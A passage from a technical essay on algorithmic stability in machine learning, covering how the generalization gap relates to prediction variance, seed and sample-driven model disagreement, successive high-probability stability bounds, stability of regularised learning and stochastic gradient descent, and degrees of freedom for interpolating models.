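Single-nearest-neighbour classification is an algorithm with a built-in table that people do use. It works like the surveyors' map, with labels in place of heights. Devroye and Wagner (1979), in *Distribution-Free Inequalities for the Deleted and Holdout Error Estimates*, note that with continuous inputs its training error is zero whatever its true error, so the gap equals its entire risk. Dropping one example changes a fresh prediction with probability at most $1/n$, so its hypothesis stability is excellent. It differs from the fixed rule with a table, however, because an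 entirely new sample gives every new case a new nearest neighbour, and many predictions change when the labels are noisy.

An inequality that Bousquet and Elisseeff take from the statistician Steele connects single replacements to prediction variance. Writing $\hat f_S(x)$ for the prediction at $x$ after training on $S$,

$$\mathrm{Var}\big[\hat f_S(x)\big] \le \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\hat f_S(x) - \hat f_{S^{(i)}}(x)\big)^2\Big].$$

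When the prediction is the mean of ten scores, replacing one score changes it by a tenth of the difference between the old and new scores. The mean square of that change is $2\sigma^2/100$, and half the sum of the ten mean squares is $\sigma^2/10$, exactly the variance of the mean. For single-nearest-neighbour with labels 0 and 1, each mean square can be as large as $2/n$, so the bound, which is half the sum of the $n$ mean squares, can be as large as 1. A variable that takes only the values 0 and 1 has a variance of at most ¼, so a hypothesis stability of order $1/n$ doesn't rule out the largest possible prediction variance.

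### Gap and variance in linear smoothers

The same separation appears in ordinary regression as in the contrived learners with coins and tables. For algorithms with fitted values $\hat y = Hy$ and fixed inputs, the expected gap is $2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)/n$, as before.

If the noise is independent across labels, the variance of the fitted value $\hat y_i$ is $\sigma^2\sum_j h_{ij}^2$, because each label contributes its own noise, scaled by its weight. Averaged over the training inputs, the prediction variance is

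$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}(H^\top H) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_{i,j} h_{ij}^2.$$

The gap includes only the weight of each label in its own fitted value, while the variance includes the squared weights of all labels in all fitted values.

For some familiar algorithms, ranking by gap is the same as ranking by variance. In least squares, $H^\top H = H$, so the gap is twice the variance. In $k$-nearest neighbours, each fitted value gives weight $1/k$ to $k$ labels, so the variance is $k \cdot \sigma^2/k^2 = \sigma^2/k$. The gap is $2\sigma^2/k$, which is again twice the variance.

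Shrinkage breaks this proportion. Multiplying every fitted value by a constant $c$ turns $H$ into $cH$, which multiplies the gap by $c$ and the variance by $c^2$. Halving $c$ halves the gap and quarters the variance. The ridge regression in the earlier comparison, which halves every least-squares coefficient, is an example. With 100 training examples, the figures are:

| Algorithm | Expected gap | Average prediction variance at the training inputs |
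|---|---|---|
| Least squares, 10 features | 0.20σ² | 0.10σ² |
| The same with coefficients halved | 0.10σ² | 0.025σ² |
| Mean of the 20 nearest examples, itself included | 0.10σ² | 0.05σ² |
| Mean of the 20 nearest other examples | 0 | 0.05σ² |

The halved regression and the 20-neighbour mean have the same gap, but the neighbour mean has twice the variance. In the bottom row, each label has zero weight in its own fitted value, so the gap is zero but the variance is not. At a new input, both neighbour means average the same 20 labels and make the same prediction. They differ only at the training inputs, like the fixed rule with and without its table.

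A positive gap guarantees some variance at the training inputs. The sum of all squared weights is at least the sum of the squared diagonal weights, so the variance is at least $\text{gap}^2/(4\sigma^2)$. For a gap of $0.10\sigma^2$, that minimum is $0.0025\sigma^2$, a tenth of the variance of the halved regression. There is no such minimum at new inputs, where the predictions of a model with a stored table might not vary at all.

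### Retrained models that disagree

Two training runs can differ even on the same sample. Most neural networks start from random weights and see the examples in random order, both of which depend on a number called the random seed. Kearns and Ron noted in 1997 that random starting points can lead an algorithm to different solutions on the same sample. *Observational Multiplicity* (2025) uses the term in its title for variation caused by sampling the data, to separate it from other reasons why equally good models disagree. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) likewise treats disagreement between models trained on the same data set as a further possibility, which arises when training is random and the class of models is not convex.

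For a numerical prediction, the total variance splits exactly into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat f) = \mathrm{Var}_S\big(\mathbb{E}_r[\hat f \mid S]\big) + \mathbb{E}_S\big[\mathrm{Var}_r(\hat f \mid S)\big],$$

where $r$ is the seed. The first term comes from the sample, after averaging over seeds, and the second from the seed, with the sample held fixed.

The gap need not register either part. If the hospital's algorithm ignored the patients' coins and instead flipped a single coin during training to choose between $g$ and $h$, its expected gap would still be zero and two runs would still disagree on 10% of new patients on average. But the seed would cause all the disagreement, so two runs with the same seed would always agree. An experimenter who changes the sample and the seed together couldn't distinguish this algorithm from the coin-sum learner.

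Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, measured how much predictions change when the training data change. For each of nine chemistry and materials data sets, they trained ten small neural networks and compared all 45 pairs. They trained each network on its own bootstrap sample, drawn with replacement from the training set and equal to it in size. Two models from the same data set differed in accuracy by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on average, but gave different labels to 8.0% to 21.8% of the test molecules.

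On BACE, a benchmark for predicting biological activity, accuracy averaged 77.9%. Accuracy differed by 1.8 points between two runs, while 16.1% of the predicted labels changed. Each molecule has only two possible labels, so when two models disagree, exactly one is wrong. In a typical pair, therefore, exactly one model was wrong on about 16% of molecules and both were wrong on about 14%.

The sample seems to be the main source of this disagreement. Averaging five networks trained on the same bootstrap from different starting weights should remove much of the variation due to the seed, but it didn't consistently reduce disagreement. Averaging five networks trained on different bootstraps, which is called *bagging*, reduced disagreement by 40% to 54% on every data set. Bootstraps only approximate fresh samples, however. Each contains only about 63% of the original examples, and any two share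 about 40% of the originals, so models trained on fresh, full-sized samples could disagree more or less.

Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, isolated the effect of the seed. They gave each pretrained image classifier a new final layer with random starting weights, then trained the whole network on medical images. They did this 50 times for each combination of data set and network design, changing only the new layer's starting weights. Of 1,000 models, all but two were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the best model in their group.

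Individual diagnoses still depended on the seed. With one design, the 50 models did not all give the same diagnosis for 1.2% of blood-cell images, and with another, for 50% of breast ultrasounds. These figures aren't comparable with the chemistry results, because an image counts even if only one of the 50 models differs from the rest. The ultrasound models were "indistinguishable" only in the sense that the test couldn't separate them, as accuracy within one group varied by up to 16 points.

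In this study, disagreement followed test error. When Lockfisch and colleagues replaced a network with a larger version of the same design, accuracy on the ultrasounds rose from 84.7% to 89.1%, and the share of images with unanimous predictions rose by 12.8 points. On X-rays, accuracy stayed at about 83% and that share hardly changed. This pattern fits a rule they cite, that for well-calibrated ensembles the expected rate of disagreement between independently trained models is about equal to their error rate on new data. The rule does not include training error, so two algorithms with the same test error would have about the same rate of disagreement even if their gaps were very different.

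## From stability to bounds on the gap

An algorithm's uniform stability, γ, puts a ceiling on its expected gap. By the swapping identity, the expected gap is an average of changes in loss after single replacements, and γ is the largest such change possible in either direction. Therefore

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[\text{gap}]\big| \le \gamma$$

whatever the distribution of the data. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.01, the gap averages at most 0.01 over many samples.

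A developer has one sample and one fitted model, and that model's gap can be large even when the average gap over samples is zero. Suppose a hospital again records a coin flip for each patient, and its algorithm looks up training patients in a table and applies a fixed rule with a 10% error to everyone else. If the number of heads is even, the table holds every recorded diagnosis and the training error is 0%. If the number is odd, the table holds a wrong diagnosis for one patient in five and the training error is 20%. New patients never match the table, so the risk is 10% either way. Half of all samples therefore give a gap of +10 points and the other half a gap of −10 points, which average to zero.

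Markov's inequality is the simplest way to turn a bound on an average into a bound for a single training sample, but it only works for quantities that are never negative. Feldman and Vondrák (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, point out that the gap can be negative. For algorithms that minimise training error, an earlier result bounds the average absolute value of the gap by a multiple of γ + 1/√n, so Markov's inequality can be applied to the absolute value instead. The resulting bound is that average divided by the allowed probability of failure. At 95% confidence, an average of 0.02 gives a bound of 0.4.

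The bound from Markov's inequality becomes looser when a developer trains many models and keeps the one with the lowest training error. Feldman and Vondrák (2019), in *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate*, give this as one reason for wanting a better bound. To keep the total probability of failure within 0.05 across 100 models, each bound may fail with a probability δ of only 0.0005, which raises Markov's factor of 1/δ from 20 to 2,000. In a bound that depends on log(1/δ) instead, the factor rises only from 3.0 to 7.6.

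### Stability error and sampling error

Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Algorithmic Stability I*, split the realised gap into two parts. Let $f_S(z)$ be the loss on example $z$ of the model fitted to $S$, and let $\bar f(z)$ be the average of that loss over models fitted to other samples. Then

$$\text{gap} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_z\big[f_S(z)-\bar f(z)\big] - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big[f_S(z_i)-\bar f(z_i)\big]}_{\text{stability error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_z\big[\bar f(z)\big] - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \bar f(z_i)}_{\text{sampling error}}.$$

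The sampling error depends only on whether the examples in this sample happen to be easier or harder than usual. The stability error comes from how this fitted model's losses differ from the average, and it is zero if the algorithm ignores its sample.

For the mean of ten scores, the sampling error is $\sigma^2$ minus the average squared distance of the scores from the population mean $\mu$, and the stability error is $2(\bar y - \mu)^2$. If the scores have a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 10 points, the stability error averages 20, which is the whole expected gap. The sampling error averages zero but accounts for most of the scatter in the realised gap. For normally distributed scores, both have a standard deviation of about 45.

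When losses lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits the sampling error to the order of √(log(1/δ)/n). A smaller γ does not reduce this term, since even a rule fixed before the sample is drawn has a sampling error. The stability error is harder to bound, because the same examples determine both the model and the losses being averaged.

### From γ√n to γ

Bousquet and Elisseeff's 2002 argument first bounds how much the gap can change when one training example is replaced. The risk changes by at most γ. In the training error, the losses on the $n-1$ remaining examples change by at most γ each, and the replaced example's loss can change by as much as 1, adding at most $1/n$ to the change in the average. The gap therefore changes by at most $2\gamma + 1/n$. By McDiarmid's inequality, a function of $n$ independent examples with this property rarely differs from its mean by much more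 than √n times the largest change one replacement can cause. The stability term is therefore of order γ√n.

If γ is about 1/n, γ√n shrinks as the sample grows, which is good enough. If γ is about 1/√n, γ√n stays roughly constant, although the bound on the expected gap still shrinks.

Feldman and Vondrák's 2018 proof borrows a technique from differential privacy, the study of algorithms whose output reveals little about any one record. The proof considers running the learning algorithm on many independent samples and using a stable selection rule to pick a run with nearly the largest gap. The whole procedure is then stable, so the expected gap of the selected run is small. If single runs often had large gaps, this expected gap would be large, so large gaps must be rare. This argument gives a stability term of order √γ.

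In February 2019 Feldman and Vondrák gave a shorter proof of the same rate. They bounded the gap on $n$ examples by the gap on a smaller set of $n'$, for which the 2002 argument gives roughly $\gamma\sqrt{n'} + 1/\sqrt{n'}$. Choosing $n' = 1/\gamma$ makes this bound $2\sqrt{\gamma}$. They then repeated the reduction over about $\log n$ levels, trimming extreme values at each level, and obtained a stability term of order $\gamma \log n \log(n/\delta)$.

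Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, shortened the proof that October and explained why the 2002 argument gives such a loose bound. That argument treats the gap as a sum of $n$ terms, one for each training example, and its bound would be the same if all $n$ terms were copies of a single random variable. But the terms are only weakly correlated, and the average product of any two is at most 4γ². The new proof groups the examples into nested blocks and adds up the contributions from about log₂ n scales (14 for 10,000 examples), which leaves a factor of log n in the bound.

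Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen removed that factor in November 2026. They handle all pairs of examples at once with a single weighted operator, so there are no scales to add up.

Take 10,000 training examples, γ = 0.01, losses between 0 and 1 and 95% confidence. Without constants, the sampling term is 0.017 and the stability terms are:

| Date of bound | Stability term | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | γ√(n log(1/δ)) | 1.7 |
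| 2018 | √(γ log(1/δ)) | 0.17 |
| February 2019 | γ log n log(n/δ) | 1.1 |
| October 2019 | γ log n log(1/δ) | 0.28 |
| November 2026 | γ log(1/δ) | 0.03 |

When losses lie between 0 and 1, the gap can't exceed 1, so a bound above 1 carries no information. The two bounds from 2019 have better rates than the 2018 bound for small γ, but at this sample size their logarithmic factors outweigh the gain from removing the square root on γ.

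The constants matter in practice. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen's stability term is 84γ log(e²/δ), or 4.2 in this example, while the 2002 argument gives about 2.5 with its constants included. At 95% confidence, their term is smaller than the 2002 one only above roughly 29,000 examples, and it falls below 1 only if γ is under about 0.0024. The table therefore ranks the bounds by how fast they grow, and a developer with 10,000 examples could not quote its last line as a guarantee.

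Uniform stability alone cannot give a better rate. *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2020) had already proved a lower bound of order γ + 1/√n. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen extend this to every confidence level with one learning problem and one γ-stable algorithm. For every $p \ge 1$, its gap has a probability of at least $e^{-p}$ of reaching

$$\frac{1}{256}\min\Big\{1,\ \gamma p + \sqrt{p/n}\Big\},$$

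where $p$ plays the part of log(1/δ). The examples in this problem have an enormous number of yes-or-no features, each true of half the population. In some samples, one feature happens to be true of more than three quarters of the examples. The algorithm then lowers its loss on examples with that feature, by more the larger the excess. Most of the training sample benefits, but only half of new examples do.

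*Stability and Deviation Optimal Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate $O(1/n)$* (2021) notes as a drawback that all high-probability bounds on the gap barely tighten once γ is below 1/√n. With 10,000 examples, cutting γ from 0.001 to 0.0001 lowers the sum of the stability and sampling terms, again without constants, only from 0.020 to 0.018, so two learners whose stability differs tenfold would get almost the same guarantee.

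### Where a small γ comes from

To use any of these bounds, someone first has to prove that an algorithm has a small γ. The loss also has to change gradually with the model, because uniform stability under zero-one loss is always 0 or 1.

*Regularised empirical risk minimisation* adds a penalty on large weights to the training error, as ridge regression does. It picks the weights $w$ that minimise

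$$F_S(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(w, z_i) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2.$$

Assume that each loss is convex in $w$ and changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance in $w$. The penalty makes $F_S$ curve upwards at least as fast as a parabola, so moving a distance $d$ away from the minimum raises it by at least $\lambda d^2/2$. Let $w$ minimise $F_S$, let $w'$ minimise the same objective after one replacement, and let $d$ be the distance between them. Applying the curvature bound at both minima and adding gives

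$$\lambda d^2 \le \big[F_S(w') - F_S(w)\big] + \big[F_{S^{(i)}}(w) - F_{S^{(i)}}(w')\big].$$

The penalty and the $n-1$ shared examples cancel on the right. Only the old and new versions of example $i$ remain, each with weight $1/n$, and moving between $w$ and $w'$ changes each of their losses by at most $Ld$. So $\lambda d^2 \le 2Ld/n$, which means that $d \le 2L/(\lambda n)$. No loss can then change by more than $L$ times that distance:

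$$\gamma \le \frac{2L^2}{\lambda n}.$$

With $L = 1$ and 10,000 examples, λ = 0.02 gives the γ of 0.01 in the example above.

A larger λ makes γ smaller but also pulls the weights towards zero, which raises the training error. Feldman and Vondrák explain that the best guarantee on expected loss for general convex problems needs γ of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, which corresponds to λ of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. The 2002 bound is useless at that setting, so the later improvements mattered for such problems. The 2018 bound guarantees with high probability that the loss exceeds the best achievable by at most a term of order $n^{-1/3}$. The 2019 bound improves this to $n^{-1/2}$, up to logarithmic factors.

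*Stochastic gradient descent*, the usual way to train neural networks, takes one training example at a time and moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the loss on it:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \alpha_t \nabla \ell(w_t, z_{i_t}).$$

Hardt, Recht and Singer (2016), in *Train faster, generalize better*, bounded the stability of stochastic gradient descent by comparing two runs that start from the same weights and take the examples in the same order, but whose samples differ in one example. When that example comes up, the two steps can point in opposite directions, and each has length at most $\alpha_t L$, so the distance between the runs grows by at most $2\alpha_t L$.

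At all other steps, both runs use the same example. Suppose the loss is convex and β-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance. If the step size α is at most 2/β, a shared step cannot increase the distance between the two runs' weights. With a single weight, the step takes $w$ to $w - \alpha \ell'(w)$. The slope of this map is $1 - \alpha\ell''(w)$, which lies between −1 and 1, so the step never moves two points further apart.

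The final distance is therefore at most $2L$ times the sum of the step sizes at which the replaced example came up, and the change in loss is at most $L$ times that distance. If the algorithm picks examples at random, each has a chance of $1/n$ of coming up at any step. Averaging over the picks gives

$$\gamma \le \frac{2L^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^T \alpha_t.$$

With $L = 1$, a constant step size of 0.001 and five passes over 10,000 examples, the step sizes add up to 50 and γ is again at most 0.01. Twenty passes would raise the limit to 0.04. As with regularisation, stability has a cost, because a small sum of step sizes limits how far training can reduce the training error. (This γ is an average over random orders. Feldman and Vondrák show that for most standard ways of picking examples, a single run's stability is rarely far from the average.)

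### Losses with kinks and losses with valleys

The argument about shared steps needs both smoothness and convexity. The loss $|w|$ is convex but has a kink at zero, so it is not smooth. If two runs are at 0.001 and −0.001, a step of size 0.1 on the same example moves them to −0.099 and 0.099, nearly a hundred times as far apart as before.

Convexity still limits how far apart the runs can move. At a shared step, the squared distance between them grows by at most $4\alpha^2L^2$, so after $T$ such steps from the same starting point the distance is at most $2\alpha L\sqrt{T}$. This adds at most $2\alpha L^2\sqrt{T}$ to the bound on γ. In the five-pass example the extra term is about 0.45, compared with 0.01 for the whole bound in the smooth case, and collecting more data doesn't reduce it if the number and size of the steps stay the same. With non-smooth losses, even one pass over the data can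 leave a gap far from zero.

Neural networks have non-convex losses, and there the trouble compounds. Ma, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks*, explain that a shared step can multiply the distance between the runs by $1 + \beta\alpha_t$. Over a whole run the factor is roughly

$$\exp\Big(\beta\sum_t \alpha_t\Big).$$

With β = 1 and step sizes that add up to 50, this is about 5 × 10²¹. To keep the factor from growing faster than a power of $T$, the step sizes have to shrink in proportion to $1/t$. With step sizes of $0.1/t$, the factor after 50,000 steps is only about 3.

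People rarely train networks with steps of order 1/t, because progress becomes so slow. When Ma and colleagues tested both step sizes on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, a network trained with steps of order 1/√t learned faster and ended with better accuracy than one trained with steps of order 1/t. They prove a stability bound for the larger steps in networks where multiplying all the weights by a constant $c$ multiplies the output by $c^3$. The predicted label then depends only on the direction of the weight vector. How much a step of a given size changes that direction depends on the vector's length, so steps of order 1/√t in the weights can amount to steps of order 1/t in the direction. The theorem applies to the loss computed after scaling the weights to unit length, and it assumes that training never fits the noise in the labels too closely.

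### Random labels

That assumption avoids a difficulty that no choice of step size can remove. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017) trained standard image classifiers to zero training error on photographs with randomly assigned labels.

Random labels are unrelated to the images, so no model can predict new ones better than chance. With two equally likely classes, a network that fits its random training labels has a training error of 0%, a risk of 50% and an expected gap of 50 points. Since γ is an upper bound on the expected gap under every distribution, including this one, it must be at least 0.5. With ten equally likely classes, it must be at least 0.9.

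The argument also works for continuous losses. If a model outputs a probability and the loss is its squared distance from a label of 0 or 1, no prediction of a coin flip has an expected loss below 0.25. A network that fits coin-flip labels almost exactly must therefore have a γ close to 0.25 or higher.

The same γ applies when a developer trains the network on correct labels, because uniform stability covers all samples. The gap on those labels may be only 0.02 in squared loss, but no bound based on a distribution-free γ can come close to that value. This is the main obstacle to explaining the performance of neural networks through uniform stability. Zhao points out more generally that the worst-case definition makes uniform stability easy to turn into guarantees, but can also make it too strong a condition for large non-convex models.

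The argument applies to a complete training procedure, including how long it runs. A network trained for ten passes might learn correct labels but fail to fit most random ones, and then the argument would not rule out a smaller γ.

Real data often lie between the two cases, with labels that are partly noise. Because of this noise, no model can get below a certain loss on new data. If the training loss falls below half that level, the gap must be at least half that level. For example, a best possible loss of 0.10 and a training loss of 0.04 mean a gap of at least 0.06. Ma and colleagues therefore assume in their theorem that the training loss never falls below half the best possible loss.

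Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy reach a similar conclusion for interpolating models. When training error is always zero, a bound on the gap is a bound on the risk, and some distributions make the risk large whatever the algorithm does. They suggest estimating risk from the leave-one-out error instead of the training error. In single-nearest-neighbour classification, for example, the training error is always zero but the leave-one-out error is informative. Their proof needs a version of uniform stability that excludes test points in the training set, and they leave open whether realistic interpolating algorithms satisfy it well enough to give a useful bound.

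### Stability on the data at hand

Another response is to drop the requirement of stability on every conceivable sample. *Distribution-dependent* stability averages the change in loss over samples from the actual distribution, so random labels don't count if the actual labels aren't random, but nobody knows that distribution. *Dataset-specific* stability measures only the effect of replacing examples in the one sample the developer has. The developer can in principle compute it, but it doesn't bound the expected gap by itself, because the algorithm might be much less stable on other samples.

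In October 2026, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker offered a way to connect the two in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*. They use a verification technique called Abstract Gradient Training, which tracks a range for each weight during training instead of a single value. At each step, the ranges contain the weights that the algorithm would have reached on any sample that differs from the real one in at most $k$ examples. After training, running the network on a test example with these ranges as weights gives a range for the loss. The width of that range is a proven limit on how much replacing $k$ training examples can change the loss. Averaging the widths over a separate validation set and adding a margin for chance gives a limit for typical examples.

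To get from one sample to the expected gap, they consider samples at every distance from it but discount the distant ones. Let $G_k$ be a proven limit on the dataset-specific stability of every sample within $k$ replacements of the real one, and let

$$B = \max_k\, G_k\, e^{-k/\sqrt{n}}.$$

$B$ approximates an exact quantity whose logarithm changes by at most 1/√n when one example changes, so McDiarmid's inequality limits how unrepresentative the real sample can be. At 95% confidence, the expected gap is at most about $3.9B$, before allowing for chance in the validation set.

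The discount gets around the random-label argument. Randomising the labels in a two-class sample would change about half of them, so with 500 examples the discount divides the stability of such a sample by about 70,000. Nearby samples still matter a lot, so to bring $B$ down to a tenth of the largest possible loss difference, the method needs informative limits for up to about 50 simultaneous replacements in those 500 examples.

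Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker tested the method on small networks. One network separated two interleaved crescents of points, with training samples of 25 to 3,200 points. Others sorted handwritten digits into odd and even, or photographs into animals and vehicles, from 500 training examples. Others detected hate speech in 500 tweets, using text representations from Gemma, Qwen and Llama language models. For photographs and tweets, a large network supplied fixed features, and the method certified only a small classifier on top.

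They report bounds orders of magnitude tighter than other provable bounds and competitive with unproven numerical estimates. On the crescents, one of those estimates consistently failed as an upper bound. For a model trained on 500 examples over 100 steps, computing limits for 100 values of $k$ took between 2.0 and 3.5 seconds. The crescents also illustrate why worst-case stability is so pessimistic, since the test point whose loss could change most usually lay far from any data.

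The guarantees are fairly loose in absolute terms. With 500 validation examples, as in the tweet experiments, the margin for chance alone keeps the final bound above about 7% of the certified loss range. The ranges also widen with depth and training time, and the bounds for the photograph classifier loosened as it grew from one hidden layer to five. The method has not yet certified the training of a whole large network.

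It also bounds the expected gap for a fixed random seed, but gives much less information about the realised gap. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker sketch a certificate for the realised gap based on the 2002 argument. This certificate has to allow in full for every possible training set, and with 500 examples it multiplies the certified loss change by about 56. For a network that can fit random labels, this brings back the original problem.

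### What a smaller bound implies

All of these theorems run from stability to a small gap, so they give no support to premise 1, which runs the other way.

A learner can also have a smaller bound than another without having a smaller gap. The coin-sum learner that switches between two classifiers has a γ of 1, the worst possible, and an expected gap of zero. A learner with a loss of 0.10 on every new example and 0.07 on every example it has stored has a γ and an expected gap of 0.03. The stability bound is much smaller for the second learner, although the first has the smaller gap. The matching lower bound doesn't help, because it shows only that some γ-stable algorithm has a gap near the limit, and most could be far below it.

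Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker propose certified bounds as a signal for choosing models, but caution that a bound may improve because the verifier's approximation is tighter, even if the true gap is unchanged. In the tweet experiments, for instance, stricter gradient clipping gave tighter bounds. Clipping limits how far any one example can move the weights, so the bounds would tighten whether or not the classifier did better on new tweets.

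Even when a model's gap is actually smaller, its risk may not be, because the risk also includes the training error. In regularised learning with $L = 1$ and 10,000 examples, setting λ to 100 makes γ at most 0.000002. It also limits the weight vector to a length of at most 0.01, so a linear model would give almost the same output for every ordinary input. If its training loss is 0.45, the stability bound implies that its risk is probably close to 0.45 too.

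Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen also bound the risk itself, under a condition that relates the variance of a model's excess loss to its mean. The risk exceeds the lowest in the class by at most a constant times the sum of two terms. The first grows with γ. The second is the *optimisation error* (the amount by which the training error exceeds the lowest that the class allows) plus its average over samples. A learner that becomes stable by fitting its data badly reduces the first term but increases the second.

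## Small gaps with poor prediction, large gaps with good prediction

Contrary to premise 2, learners that are insensitive to their sample do not always predict better. The least sensitive learner possible ignores its sample and returns the same model every time. In the diabetes example, it could predict "no diabetes" for every woman. If a third of women develop the disease, its expected error is 33% on both training and new records. Its expected gap and its uniform stability γ are both zero, the best possible values, but it predicts worse than logistic regression, which has an error of 22.6%. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues (2010), in *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence*, note that a rule of this kind always has a small gap but need not come close to the lowest achievable risk.

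A learner that does respond to its data can fail in the same way. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example using functions from the whole numbers 0 to 18 to the same set, with arithmetic modulo 19 (keeping only the remainder after division by 19). One class contains all functions of the form $a_1x + a_0$, and another all functions of the form $x^3 - 4x^2 + a_1x + a_0$. Each class has 19 × 19 = 361 members, few enough for Hoeffding's inequality to cover them all at once. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, training error and risk differ by at most about 2.2 percentage points for every function in either class.

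Suppose the true rule is $f(x) = x$ and all 19 inputs are equally likely. The linear class contains this rule, so a learner that uses it can reach zero error. A cubic from the other class agrees with the true rule at three inputs at most, because their difference is also a cubic and has no more than three zeros. A learner that uses the cubic class therefore gets at least 16 of the 19 inputs wrong, an error of at least 84%, even though its gap is at most 2.2 points. If the true rule were $x^3 - 4x^2 - 6x + 9$, the cubic class would be the one that predicts well, but the guarantee on the gap would be the same.

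Ebtekar and colleagues link this to the "no free lunch" theorems. Once a learner has seen the true values at three inputs, $19^{16}$ functions still fit them, and at any other input each of the 19 possible values occurs equally often among these functions. Averaged over all these functions, every learner, from a constant predictor to a highly erratic algorithm, has an error of 18/19 at an unseen input. Insensitivity can therefore improve predictions only for some kinds of true rule.

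### When the gap is the test error

An interpolating model has zero training error, so its gap equals its risk. Ranking two such models by gap is therefore the same as ranking them by risk. Premise 2 holds here by definition, and the gap gives no information beyond the held-out error. Using the gap to compare an interpolating model with other models is less reliable. An interpolating model with a 10% held-out error has a gap of 10 points, while the constant predictor with a 33% error has no gap.

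In regression with noise variance $\sigma^2$, no model has a risk below $\sigma^2$, so an interpolating model, which has zero training error, has an expected gap of at least $\sigma^2$. Some interpolating models approach this minimum as the sample grows, so they predict almost as well as possible despite a gap of about $\sigma^2$. Researchers call this *benign overfitting*.

A model that predicts the mean label of the 20 nearest training examples can be made to interpolate by adding a table that returns the stored label at each training input. At a new input, the model averages 20 labels, so their noise contributes only $\sigma^2/20$ to its error. At a training input, it returns a single noisy label. A new label at that input has its own independent noise, so the expected squared error is $2\sigma^2$. The model can therefore predict worse at training inputs than at new ones. Patil and colleagues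 use this difference to explain why classical degrees of freedom, which equal $n$ for every interpolating model, cannot be used to distinguish good interpolating models from bad ones.

### Degrees of freedom for fresh inputs

Patil and colleagues propose a measure that uses least squares as a ruler. The expected gap of least squares at fresh inputs, $\sigma^2\big(d/n + d/(n-d-1)\big)$ for a linear true mean and $d$ Gaussian features, rises from zero to infinity as $d$ goes from 0 to $n-1$. For any other model, one can solve for the $d$ at which least squares would have the same gap. This $d$, which need not be a whole number, is the model's *random-input degrees of freedom*. If $x$ is the model's gap divided by $\sigma^2$, then for large samples

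$$\mathrm{df} \approx n\left(1 + \frac{x}{2} - \sqrt{1 + \frac{x^2}{4}}\right).$$

For small gaps, the number of degrees of freedom is close to $nx/2$, the classical relation. With 100 examples, an interpolating model with a risk of $1.5\sigma^2$ has about 50 degrees of freedom, and one with a risk of $10\sigma^2$ has about 89. No interpolating model can have fewer than about 38, because its gap is at least $\sigma^2$.

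To estimate the measure, an analyst subtracts the training error from a cross-validated error and uses the error of the best available model in place of $\sigma^2$. At a given sample size and noise level, the measure is only the gap on a different scale. Ranking interpolating models by it is still the same as ranking them by test error.

A variant of the measure does add information. Patil and colleagues replace the training labels with pure noise of variance $\sigma^2$, retrain, and convert the resulting gap into degrees of freedom in the same way. They call this number *intrinsic*, because it reflects how readily the algorithm fits noise, and call the one based on the real labels *emergent*.

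For an interpolating model whose predictions are weighted sums of the training labels, with weights $L(x_0)$ at a new input $x_0$, the gap on pure noise is

$$\sigma^2\big(1 + \mathbb{E}\|L(x_0)\|^2\big).$$

Here $\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\|L(x_0)\|^2$ is the average prediction variance at new inputs. Within this family, the gap on pure noise is smaller exactly when the prediction variance is smaller, which is not true of weighted sums of labels in general. Single-nearest-neighbour regression puts a weight of 1 on one label, so its gap on noise is $2\sigma^2$. With 100 examples, this gives 58 intrinsic degrees of freedom. The 20-neighbour mean with a table has a gap of $1.05\sigma^2$ and 39 intrinsic degrees of freedom. On real labels, the gap also includes the squared bias at fresh inputs, so it equals the full risk.

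Patil and colleagues illustrate the measure with *ridgeless regression* on 100 simulated examples and between 1 and 300 features. With up to 100 features, this is ordinary least squares. With more, infinitely many coefficient vectors fit the training data exactly, and the algorithm picks the shortest. The true mean is nonlinear, so extra features help the linear model approximate it.

As the number of features grows, the test error falls, climbs to a peak near 100 features, and falls again, a pattern called *double descent*. The error is lowest beyond 100 features, among the interpolating models. Classical degrees of freedom rise to 100 and stay there. The intrinsic random-input version falls again beyond 100 features, so the best model has relatively low complexity on this measure.

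For uncorrelated Gaussian features, the intrinsic figures follow from a short calculation. With $p > n+1$ features, the average of $\|L(x_0)\|^2$ is $n/(p-n-1)$. With 100 examples this gives:

| Features | Classical degrees of freedom | Gap on pure noise | Intrinsic degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 1.52σ² | 50 |
| 90 | 90 | 10.90σ² | 90 |
| 110 | 100 | 12.11σ² | 91 |
| 150 | 100 | 3.04σ² | 69 |
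| 300 | 100 | 1.50σ² | 50 |

With 110 features, fitting the noise exactly often takes large coefficients, which make predictions worse at new inputs. With 300 features, so many coefficient vectors fit exactly that the shortest one has fairly small coefficients.

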